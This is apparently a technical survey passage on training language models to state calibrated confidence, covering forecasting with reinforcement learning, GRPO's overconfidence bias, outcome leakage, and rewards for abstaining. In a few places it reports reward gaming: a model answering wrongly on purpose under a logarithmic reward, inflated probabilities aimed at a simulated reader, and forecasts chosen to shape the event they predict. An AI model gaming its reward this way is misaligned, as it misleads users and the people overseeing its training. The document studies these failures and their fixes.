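A forecaster less accurate than the market can still make money if it correctly judges whether the price is too high or too low. Suppose an event has a 55 percent chance, the market price is 50 cents, and the model's forecast is 70 percent. The market is closer to the true chance, but its price is too low, so a share the model buys for 51 cents pays 55 cents on average. Nearly all the model's actual profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price was close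 to 0 or 100 cents, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance.

The untrained model made a profit too, so training doesn't account for all of the $52. The simulation also assumes that someone would have traded at the last quoted price, which isn't certain in a market with few buyers and sellers.

### How outcomes leak into training and tests

Waiting for future events would make training very slow, so developers usually train on past events and hide the outcomes from the model. Hiding them completely is difficult. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how a model can learn an outcome from later text even if the question never appears there. For example, articles about a president's first hundred days in office reveal who won the election. Search tools can also leak outcomes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that later material can get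 past a date filter when the recorded dates are unreliable.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. One example is the question of whether a company will go bankrupt by the end of next year. If someone collects resolved questions today, the collection will include this one only if the company has already gone bankrupt. A model could score well on such questions by always forecasting "yes".

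Turtel and colleagues took precautions against these problems in their test set. All the test forecasts date from after the last training question resolved. They kept only questions whose original closing date had passed, and they used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove questions with headlines that revealed later information. They describe these as extra steps for the test set, so the training questions may still contain leaks. If a training headline reveals the outcome, the model can earn a high reward with an extreme forecast, and it could learn to trust headlines too much.

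### Larger models and forecasters that search

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score and 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier penalty fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large but did not receive this training, had a Brier penalty of 0.211. A second language model read later news to determine what had happened. It could make mistakes, but it never saw the forecasts, so the model in training couldn't influence its judgments with confident wording.

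Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports similar gains for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Mantic's research agents first gathered background material on about 10,000 questions, and the model then learned to forecast from it. The Metaculus test score is logarithmic, with 0 for a constant forecast of 50 percent and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the trained model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 0.65 to 0.69. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded.

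However, Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The background material for a training question from autumn 2025 could therefore mention the answer to a test question. A model may not learn many such answers from 10,000 questions, but some of the gain could still come from leakage.

The strongest results from 2026 don't have this overlap. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The model's developers released its weights in July 2025, before any of these events, so it can't have memorized the outcomes in its original training.

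This model searches a news archive that ends at the forecast date, reads articles, runs calculations, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts each event on about four dates on average and gets a separate Brier reward each time. Many questions have more than two options, so the Brier penalty in the table sums the squared errors over all options and ranges from 0 to 2. Forecast-Dojo and FutureX are sets of test questions.

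| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier penalty, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier penalty, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
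| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought the model close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model from February 2026, but the trained model still did worse than the betting market. On Forecast-Dojo, the market typically gave the actual outcome about twice as much probability as the untrained model did, and about 1.5 times as much as the trained model did.

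To find out what training had improved, Ye and colleagues had models forecast from articles that another model had found. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier penalty was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Replacing the untrained model's articles with the trained model's lowered the penalty by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, with the rest from better searching.

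Some forecasting questions, such as who will be a company's next chief executive, don't come with options. The model has to name someone, so the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer can return. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a reward that, in the form Ye and colleagues reproduce, gives 2 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward plus an extra point for being right. The Brier penalty then counts half as much relative to correctness, so the model keeps a substantial incentive to improve even when p, its chance of being right, is small. With the extra point, the model was more accurate and had an equally good Brier score on validation questions, and it answered "Unknown" in only about 4 percent of samples. This supports the idea that the RLCR reward gives too little incentive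 on hard questions.

### Why GRPO makes forecasters overconfident

Ordinary GRPO produces extreme forecasts because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. All rollouts for a forecasting question share one outcome, so this division removes information needed for calibration.

Suppose the forecasts in a group cluster closely around q, and one rollout forecasts q + d, where d is small. If the event happens, this rollout's reward is above the group's mean by about 2(1 − q)d. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is below the mean by about 2qd. With a true chance of p, the average difference is

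p × 2(1 − q)d − (1 − p) × 2qd = 2(p − q)d

Training therefore pushes the forecasts up when q is below p, down when q is above p, and in neither direction when q = p.

Ordinary GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of σ, the rewards have one of about 2(1 − q)σ when the event happens and 2qσ when it doesn't. The factors 2(1 − q) and 2q cancel, which leaves

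p × d/σ − (1 − p) × d/σ = (2p − 1)d/σ

The direction in which training pushes the forecasts no longer depends on q. When p = 0.7, training pushes them up even if they are already at 0.7, and continues until they reach the top of the scale. When p is below one half, it pushes them to the bottom. The logarithmic score has the same problem because its slopes, 1/q and 1/(1 − q), cancel in the same way.

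An example with two rollouts shows what the division removes. The true chance is 0.7, and the rollouts forecast 0.65 and 0.75.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.65 | −0.1225 | −0.4225 | −0.2125 |
| Reward for 0.75 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 | −0.2125 |
| Score of 0.75 after subtracting the mean | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Score of 0.75 after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

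The two forecasts are equally good on average, and subtracting the mean doesn't change that. After the division, a small, frequent gain counts as much as a large, rare loss, so the higher forecast looks better. A judge who only picks the better forecast, without saying how much better it is, rewards overconfidence for the same reason.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced the problem to this division and tested it in two experiments using the logarithmic score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and the researchers scored its predictions against laboratory results.

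They compared GRPO with PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts. The AUC here measures how well the forecasts separate "yes" cases from "no" cases, instead of right answers from wrong ones.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | AUC, artificial | ECE, genes | AUC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
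| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO learned to predict a probability of 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. It always favored the more likely answer and was right 75 percent of the time, but its confidence was 99 percent, which gives the ECE of 0.24. Accuracy was about the same for all four algorithms in both experiments, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

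In the gene experiment, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same training step as the other methods, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. The table therefore shows GRPO after this decline, and stopping earlier might have given a better model. Removing the division is a simpler fix than stopping early. GRPO's updates then equal RLOO's on average, except for a constant factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G rollouts.

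The size of the bias depends on how concentrated the forecasts are. When Bereket and Leskovec simulated forecasts spread evenly over the whole scale, the division did little harm, but the bias grew as the forecasts moved closer together. Ye and colleagues describe the bias as a distorted target. Training pushes the forecasts toward each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event with a true chance of 0.7 and forecasts close to 0.7, the target is about 0.84, and once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.92. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability from one option to another.

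Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. When the reward was the logarithmic score, the division raised the Brier penalty on Forecast-Dojo from 0.687 to 0.779. When the reward was the Brier score, the penalty rose from 0.673 to 0.763, but roughly half of that increase came from outputs without a valid forecast, which were more common with the division. Among valid forecasts, accuracy with and without the division didn't differ significantly under either reward.

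### Slow outcomes and few independent events

Even an unbiased algorithm learns slowly from events, because a single outcome provides little information about a probability. Suppose a model forecasts 0.6 for events that have a 70 percent chance. By the formulas above, each event that happens pushes the forecast up with strength 0.8, and each one that doesn't happen pushes it down with strength 1.2. The average push is 0.2 upward, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. It takes about 84 independent events for the average push to be twice its standard error.

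Training on a single outcome can also reward poor reasoning that happened to lead to the right forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that such training can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes the outcome. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their models' calibrated predictions don't necessarily come from rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

Developers can't solve this just by writing more questions, because questions about the same election or recession have related outcomes. Ye and colleagues' 3,965 training forecasts, for example, depend on only 1,028 outcomes. Asking about the same event on several dates still helped, even with the same number of rollouts per training step, probably because the model saw different evidence each time. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. Question quality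 also matters. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from news made performance worse, while a carefully selected set of them was useful.

Developers can't reward a forecast until its outcome is known, so they can't train on a question about 2030 before then. Past events are usable only if they happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, so a newer model leaves fewer to train on. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents on live questions as they resolve, which prevents outcomes from leaking. The agents improved over eight consecutive days of training, as measured on a fixed set of 500 questions. In a run this short, however, they can learn only from questions that resolve within days.

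Developers can also reward a model for matching the current market price, which is available immediately. The survey describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model trained to match it also learns the market's mistakes.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An honest forecast earns the highest expected reward only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption Ye and colleagues state in their proof. Training on past events satisfies this assumption, but live training may violate it if people act on the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues note that prediction markets often inform policy decisions, so a model's forecasts could reach people who influence the outcome.

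Suppose a model publishes a probability q that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money, so that the true chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8q.

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The only calibrated forecast is 0.5, and it has the highest penalty. The expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and normally a forecaster can't change the second term. Here the model can reduce it by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable. Forecasts of 0 and 1 earn the same reward, although the bank is nine times as likely to fail after a forecast of 1, so the reward does not favor the less harmful forecast.

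The training algorithm affects how much of this incentive reaches the model. Suppose the model publishes one forecast from a group of similar rollouts, and the trainer scores the whole group against the outcome. The published forecast's effect on the bank then changes all the rewards by nearly the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels most of that change. Under the formula for GRPO without the division, the forecasts would move toward 0.5. PPO's estimate of the expected reward doesn't depend on the outcome, so PPO would keep the incentive to make the outcome predictable. These predictions come from the formulas, and the forecasting experiments above don't test them.

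Useful warnings create the opposite problem. If a model gives an 80 percent chance that a hospital will run out of beds, and the hospital adds beds in time, the forecast receives a large penalty even though it helped prevent the shortage. Training on such outcomes would teach the model to give weaker warnings. A developer could instead ask for the chance of a shortage if the hospital adds no beds, but that forecast can be scored only when the hospital adds none.

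## Rewarding the choice to answer or abstain

A forecasting model gives a probability and leaves the decision to someone else, but a model that answers questions usually has to decide for itself whether to answer or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

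*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes models' guessing to the way people grade them. Most tests have the same flaw as RLVR's reward, because guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains an invented fact. Developers who train with a better reward will still compare models on these tests, most of which favor guessing.

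The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy because it got slightly fewer questions right.

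### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the scores are

1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so answering pays only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and it should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, evidently a slip, since the formula gives 3 and so does the 2026 version.)

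Exams for people have long used such penalties. The SAT, the American college admission test, used to have one and told students about it in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want prompts to tell models about the penalty in the same way. A model has what they call *behavioral calibration* if, at every stated threshold t, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above t and abstains on the rest. The model never has to state a probability, and an evaluator can test it by changing t and counting the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

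### From thresholds to the Brier score

The threshold rule also leads to the Brier score when a model always answers and states a confidence q. Each user has a threshold t and uses the answer only if q is at least t. Multiplying every score by 1 − t keeps the penalties finite. A right answer is then worth 1 − t to a user who relies on it, a wrong answer is worth −t, and an ignored answer is worth 0. This scaling doesn't change any user's best choice, but it changes how much each user counts in an average.

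Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only users with thresholds up to q rely on the answer, so its average value is

∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2 if it is right

−∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2 if it is wrong

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q². If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both are equal to

c − (q − c)²

This is the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues. The confidence the model states after answering can't change c, so it affects only the second term, the negated Brier score.

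The derivation shows which users lose when a model misstates its confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and the model states 0.9. Users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 then rely on an answer they should ignore, and a user with threshold t loses t − 0.6 on average. Plotted against t, these losses form a triangle with an area of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. If the model states 0.4 instead, users with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 ignore an answer they should use, and the triangle's area is 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

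Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and a user has threshold t. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the user receives p − t on average when p is above t, and nothing otherwise. No user receives less when the answer is more likely to be right, so the average reward across users gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. On hard questions, this average rises only slowly with p, because few users have thresholds low enough to benefit. An answer with a 5 percent chance of being right, for example, is useful only to users with thresholds below 5 percent.

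*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that proper scores for yes-or-no events can be written as averages over thresholds in this way, with different weights producing different scores. Tan and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that also train the answer. Any non-negative weighting of the thresholds, as long as the average is finite, gives a reward under which a model never gains by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Conversely, every such reward in their setting is a weighted average of this kind plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

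### BAS and the weight on cautious users

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same idea to evaluate models. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the original scores of Kalai and colleagues over all thresholds, without multiplying by 1 − t first. The result for one answer is

q if it is right, and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong

Tan and colleagues used this formula, the Brier-log hybrid, for training. It penalizes overconfidence heavily because of the most cautious users. At a threshold of t = 0.99, an error loses 99 points, so stating 0.995 for a wrong answer brings a very large penalty even though few users have thresholds that high.

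The table shows how each threshold's weight determines the score. The weights apply to the rescaled values, 1 − t and −t.

| Weight on threshold t | If right | If wrong | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every t | q − q²/2 | −q²/2 | Half the RLCR reward |
| 1/(1 − t) | q | q + ln(1 − q) | BAS |
| 1/(t(1 − t)), from ε to 1 − ε | ln(q/ε) | ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) | Logarithmic score plus a bonus for being right |

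The third row puts most of the weight on users who accept almost anything or almost nothing. Its bonus for a correct answer is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 6.9 when ε is 0.001. Adding the same bonus to the clipped logarithmic score of *Rewarding Doubt* would make that score safe for training answers.

A model that always states a confidence of zero gets a BAS of zero. All twelve models that Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users with evenly spread thresholds would have done better to ignore the models. On multiple-choice medical questions, all twelve scored above zero. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, which are no longer the strongest available.

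BAS also differed between two models with similar expected calibration error (ECE). On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had ECEs of 0.68 and 0.69 and ranked their answers about equally well, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26, respectively. Llama had given more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

Two simple remedies helped. One was to ask for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and keep the most likely one. The other was to correct the stated confidences with isotonic regression. The last column of the table gives the BAS of a hypothetical model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. For an accuracy of a, this BAS is a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

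| Model, on SimpleQA | Accuracy | BAS, asked directly | BAS, three candidates | BAS, corrected | BAS, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

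The correction removed the harm but had little other benefit. All five models scored about the same as they would have by stating the same low confidence on every question. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues correctly describe this as a substantial improvement in reliability, but a user still couldn't identify many answers worth relying on.

Because the penalty is unlimited, a few confident wrong answers can strongly affect BAS. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.999 scores −5.9, which cancels about six right answers at the same confidence. At 0.9999 it scores −8.2. As with the logarithmic score, an evaluator has to cap the confidence below 1, and the choice of cap can change the average considerably.

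### Training with a reward for abstaining

The simplest abstention reward uses a single threshold. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. It compares this reward with a 0-or-1 reward, using GRPO for both.

The effect depends on the other rollouts for the same prompt. The table gives the score that GRPO assigns to each kind of output in three possible groups of eight rollouts.

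| Group | Scores with the 0-or-1 reward | Scores with the three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 4 abstain | all 0 | abstain +1, wrong −1 |
| 1 right, 3 wrong, 4 abstain | right +2.65, abstain and wrong −0.38 | right +1.89, abstain +0.38, wrong −1.13 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong, 4 abstain | right +1.29, abstain and wrong −0.77 | right +1.13, abstain −0.38, wrong −1.89 |

Under the 0-or-1 reward, abstaining never gets a positive score, and it gets a negative one whenever another rollout is right. In the experiment, abstention quickly fell to almost zero under this reward but stayed at a meaningful level under the three-valued one. With the three-valued reward, abstaining gets a negative score only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, as expected from a 50 percent threshold. The middle row is therefore an exception to what *TruthRL* says, which is that groups with at least one right answer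 penalize abstention.

The same reward can teach a model to abstain too much. Suppose the model gets 40 percent of a certain kind of question right and can't tell which of its answers are right. Answering earns −0.2 on average, so training favors "I don't know". Abstaining is the best choice for now, but it also stops the model from learning to solve these questions. When all eight rollouts for a prompt abstain, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model still answers in 2 percent of its rollouts, only about 15 percent of groups of eight contain an answer.

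Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to handle every confidence threshold t. For each maths problem, they drew a random t, put Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule in the prompt, and rewarded the model by that rule. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

This failed in several ways. The model refused about the same share of questions whatever the value of t in the prompt. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and its accuracy there was often lower than that of a model trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, where the model should answer only when certain, it still gave some wrong answers.

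Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy training. Each rollout shows the model what happens at only one threshold, so the model has to learn from many rollouts how its behavior should change with the threshold in the prompt. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. They grow so fast near t = 1 that their average over evenly spread thresholds is infinite, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel much of this effect. Wu, Liu and colleagues show results for only 60 training steps, so a longer run might have done better.

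Their second method has the model answer and state a confidence before any threshold is applied. The reward is averaged over all thresholds, and weighting them evenly gives the RLCR reward. They also tried the weighting that produces the logarithmic score. Every rollout contains an answer, so the model can't avoid the reward by abstaining, and each rollout provides information about all the thresholds. At test time, a program compares the stated confidence with the user's threshold t and either shows the answer or replaces it with "I don't know".

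To measure the benefit, they compared the ratio of right to wrong answers that users would see, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the trained model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 for the trained model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

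This doesn't mean that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5, because the measure compares each model with itself to show how well it can pick out its own wrong answers. The measure also doesn't account for how many questions go unanswered, so a model could score very well by answering only the two or three questions it was surest of. To cover this, Wu, Liu and colleagues separately require that, of the questions on which a model abstains at threshold t, it could have answered less than a fraction t correctly.

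The maths training partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was much lower. A model that knows very few of the answers can reach that calibration error fairly easily by always stating low confidence, so this is weaker evidence than the maths result.

They found a strong alternative in the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the expected reward. With a 0-or-1 reward, the critic estimates the chance of being right. A developer can use this estimate as the confidence without having the model write a number, but has to keep the critic after training.

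All these methods need a rule for questions that have no answer. If the answer key counts "not enough information" as right, the best response is to give that answer with full confidence. Otherwise, it is to guess with confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which response developers should encourage.

### One threshold for many users

A model trained at a single threshold suits only users who share that threshold. Suppose a model trained with the three-valued reward answers whenever its chance of being right is above 50 percent. A doctor whose threshold is 75 percent will get some answers with a 60 percent chance of being right, and each one loses 0.6 points on average. A quiz player whose threshold is 25 percent will get "I don't know" when the model has a 40 percent chance of being right, although answering would have earned an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 points.

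Kalai and colleagues point out that if the confidence threshold for answering is not stated, no single model can be best for all users unless it is always right. OpenAI's guidance ranks a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, which is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can adapt to a threshold in the prompt. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule with each question. They also tested a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

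The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers with no rule stated in the prompt, calculated from the published scores. It also gives the average score with a penalty of 1 stated in the prompt.

| Model | Right and wrong, single answer | Right and wrong, with agreement check | Score at penalty 1, single answer | Score at penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28% | 61%, 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
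| GPT-5 | 49%, 44% | 42%, 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47% | 36%, 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30% | 34%, 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When both the prompt and the score included the penalty, the check improved the results for all four models.

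Unlike the small model that ByteDance trained with random thresholds, the models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but still not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt set 75 percent as the minimum chance of success for answering.

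Stated thresholds are a fair way to test models, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely include one in a real request. The developer of a medical or legal product could set a threshold in the instructions the model receives before each conversation. For a general assistant, stating its confidence in each answer is more flexible, because readers can apply their own thresholds.

### When the choice doesn't follow the stated confidence

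BAS and the averaged reward both assume that someone uses the answer when the stated confidence is at least t and ignores it otherwise. If the model makes this choice itself, its choice can contradict its stated confidence. The three-valued reward trains only the choice, and the Brier term trains only the confidence, with no option to abstain, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

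Suppose the prompt sets a threshold of 0.75, and the model states a confidence of 0.6 but answers anyway. If 60 percent of such answers are right, the confidence was accurate and the decision to answer was a mistake. If 80 percent are right, the decision was good and the confidence was too low. An evaluator can tell which by checking the answers in many of these contradictory cases. Rewarding consistency alone wouldn't help, because a model can be consistent by always stating 0.99 and always answering.

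Wu, Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the program choose whether to answer or abstain, much as Jev's users do when they set a confidence cutoff. The choice then always follows the confidence number, and a user can change the threshold without retraining the model. The number still has to be accurate, and the model has to write the whole answer before the program can discard it.

Discarding a long solution because of one doubtful step is also wasteful. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore trained a version that gives a confidence for each step. Replacing a step with "I don't know" would make the rest of a proof hard to follow, so the interface shows the full solution and highlights the doubtful parts. The training data show only whether the final answer is right, which makes it harder for the model to learn which step is wrong. On the measure of improvement described above, this version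 scored 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.806 for discarding whole answers.

A cutoff is harder to apply to an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, because the agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file before it states its confidence in the result. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses BAS to score agents' confidence in their completed attempts. Asking the agent and comparing several samples, two common ways to estimate confidence, both gave near-maximal values to failed attempts. A user with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted those failures.

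## Reward from the choices a reader makes

A confidence cutoff is easy to apply when an answer comes with a single number. But a page about an illness makes dozens of claims, and its tone and level of detail affect which ones people believe. Two papers therefore reward a model based on what someone does after reading its text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the reader's forecasts. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) rewards the model when a listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

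### A score for the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its texts lead readers to calibrated forecasts about related questions. One of their queries asks the model to write about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board a ship. The reader then has to say which book this is, and gives each possible title a probability. The reward is the logarithmic score of that forecast:

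R = ln (probability the reader gives to the right answer)

The right answer is *Treasure Island*. If the paragraph gives *Treasure Island* a 70 percent chance and *Kidnapped* 30 percent, and the reader adopts these figures, the reward is ln 0.7 = −0.36. If the paragraph mentions only *Kidnapped*, the right title gets a probability of zero. The trainer replaces zero with 0.0001, so the reward is −9.2.

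When Tan and colleagues applied the logarithmic score to a model's confidence in its own answers, the model learned to answer wrongly on purpose. That exploit doesn't work here, because the reader forecasts which title is right, and the model can't change which one is. If the model writes a deliberately wrong paragraph, the reader gives the right title almost no probability, and the model gets close to the worst possible reward.

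Band and colleagues would ideally reward the decisions people make with a text, such as a doctor's choice of treatment, but such decisions are hard to trace back to the text. Forecasts are a reasonable substitute because a reader with calibrated probabilities can work out which choice has the lowest expected loss.

### Training with a simulated reader

The training has two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B, a small open model, wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 queries. Anthropic's Claude 2 merged each set of eight into one paragraph, with statements of confidence based on how many of the eight contained each claim. Fine-tuning Llama on these summaries taught it to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

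The second stage is reinforcement learning with PPO, which ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each. That is 768,000 paragraphs, far too many for people to read, so Band and colleagues had Claude make forecasts for a smaller set and trained two networks to imitate Claude. One network lists the answers a paragraph proposes, and the other gives each answer a probability.

These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a paragraph can earn a higher reward by inflating all of them. If it led the simulated reader to put 0.9 on each of three titles, it would earn −0.11 whichever of them was right, while honest probabilities of one third each would earn −1.10. Band and colleagues therefore subtract five times the gap between the total and 1. In this example the total is 2.7, so the penalty is 8.5. They prove that any multiplier above 1 makes the score strictly proper again.

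The proof covers forecasts that can give every possible answer some probability, but the simulated reader gives zero to any answer the paragraph doesn't name. Suppose the model's knowledge supports a 60 percent chance for one book, 30 percent for another, and 10 percent for a book it can't name. The expected reward is highest when the reader puts 67 percent on the first book and 33 percent on the second, because probability assigned to "something else" adds nothing to the reward. The reward therefore favors some overconfidence on questions where the model may be unable to name the right answer.

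The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). Both are calculated from the reader's forecasts, except for the biographies, where Claude checked each claim. The comparison model was trained with a reward for correct paragraphs, and its output includes no statements of confidence.

| Test and reader | Trained for correctness | Summaries only | Summaries, then reader reward |
|---|---|---|---|
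| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Science exams, simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

With the simulated reader, the comparison model's confidence counts as 100 percent, so its ECE equals its error rate. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including any doubt in the answers, which the model learned from the summaries. The reader reward then cut the remaining ECE on trivia by about a third and raised accuracy by almost four points. The model's confidences covered a wide range, so it wasn't using its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

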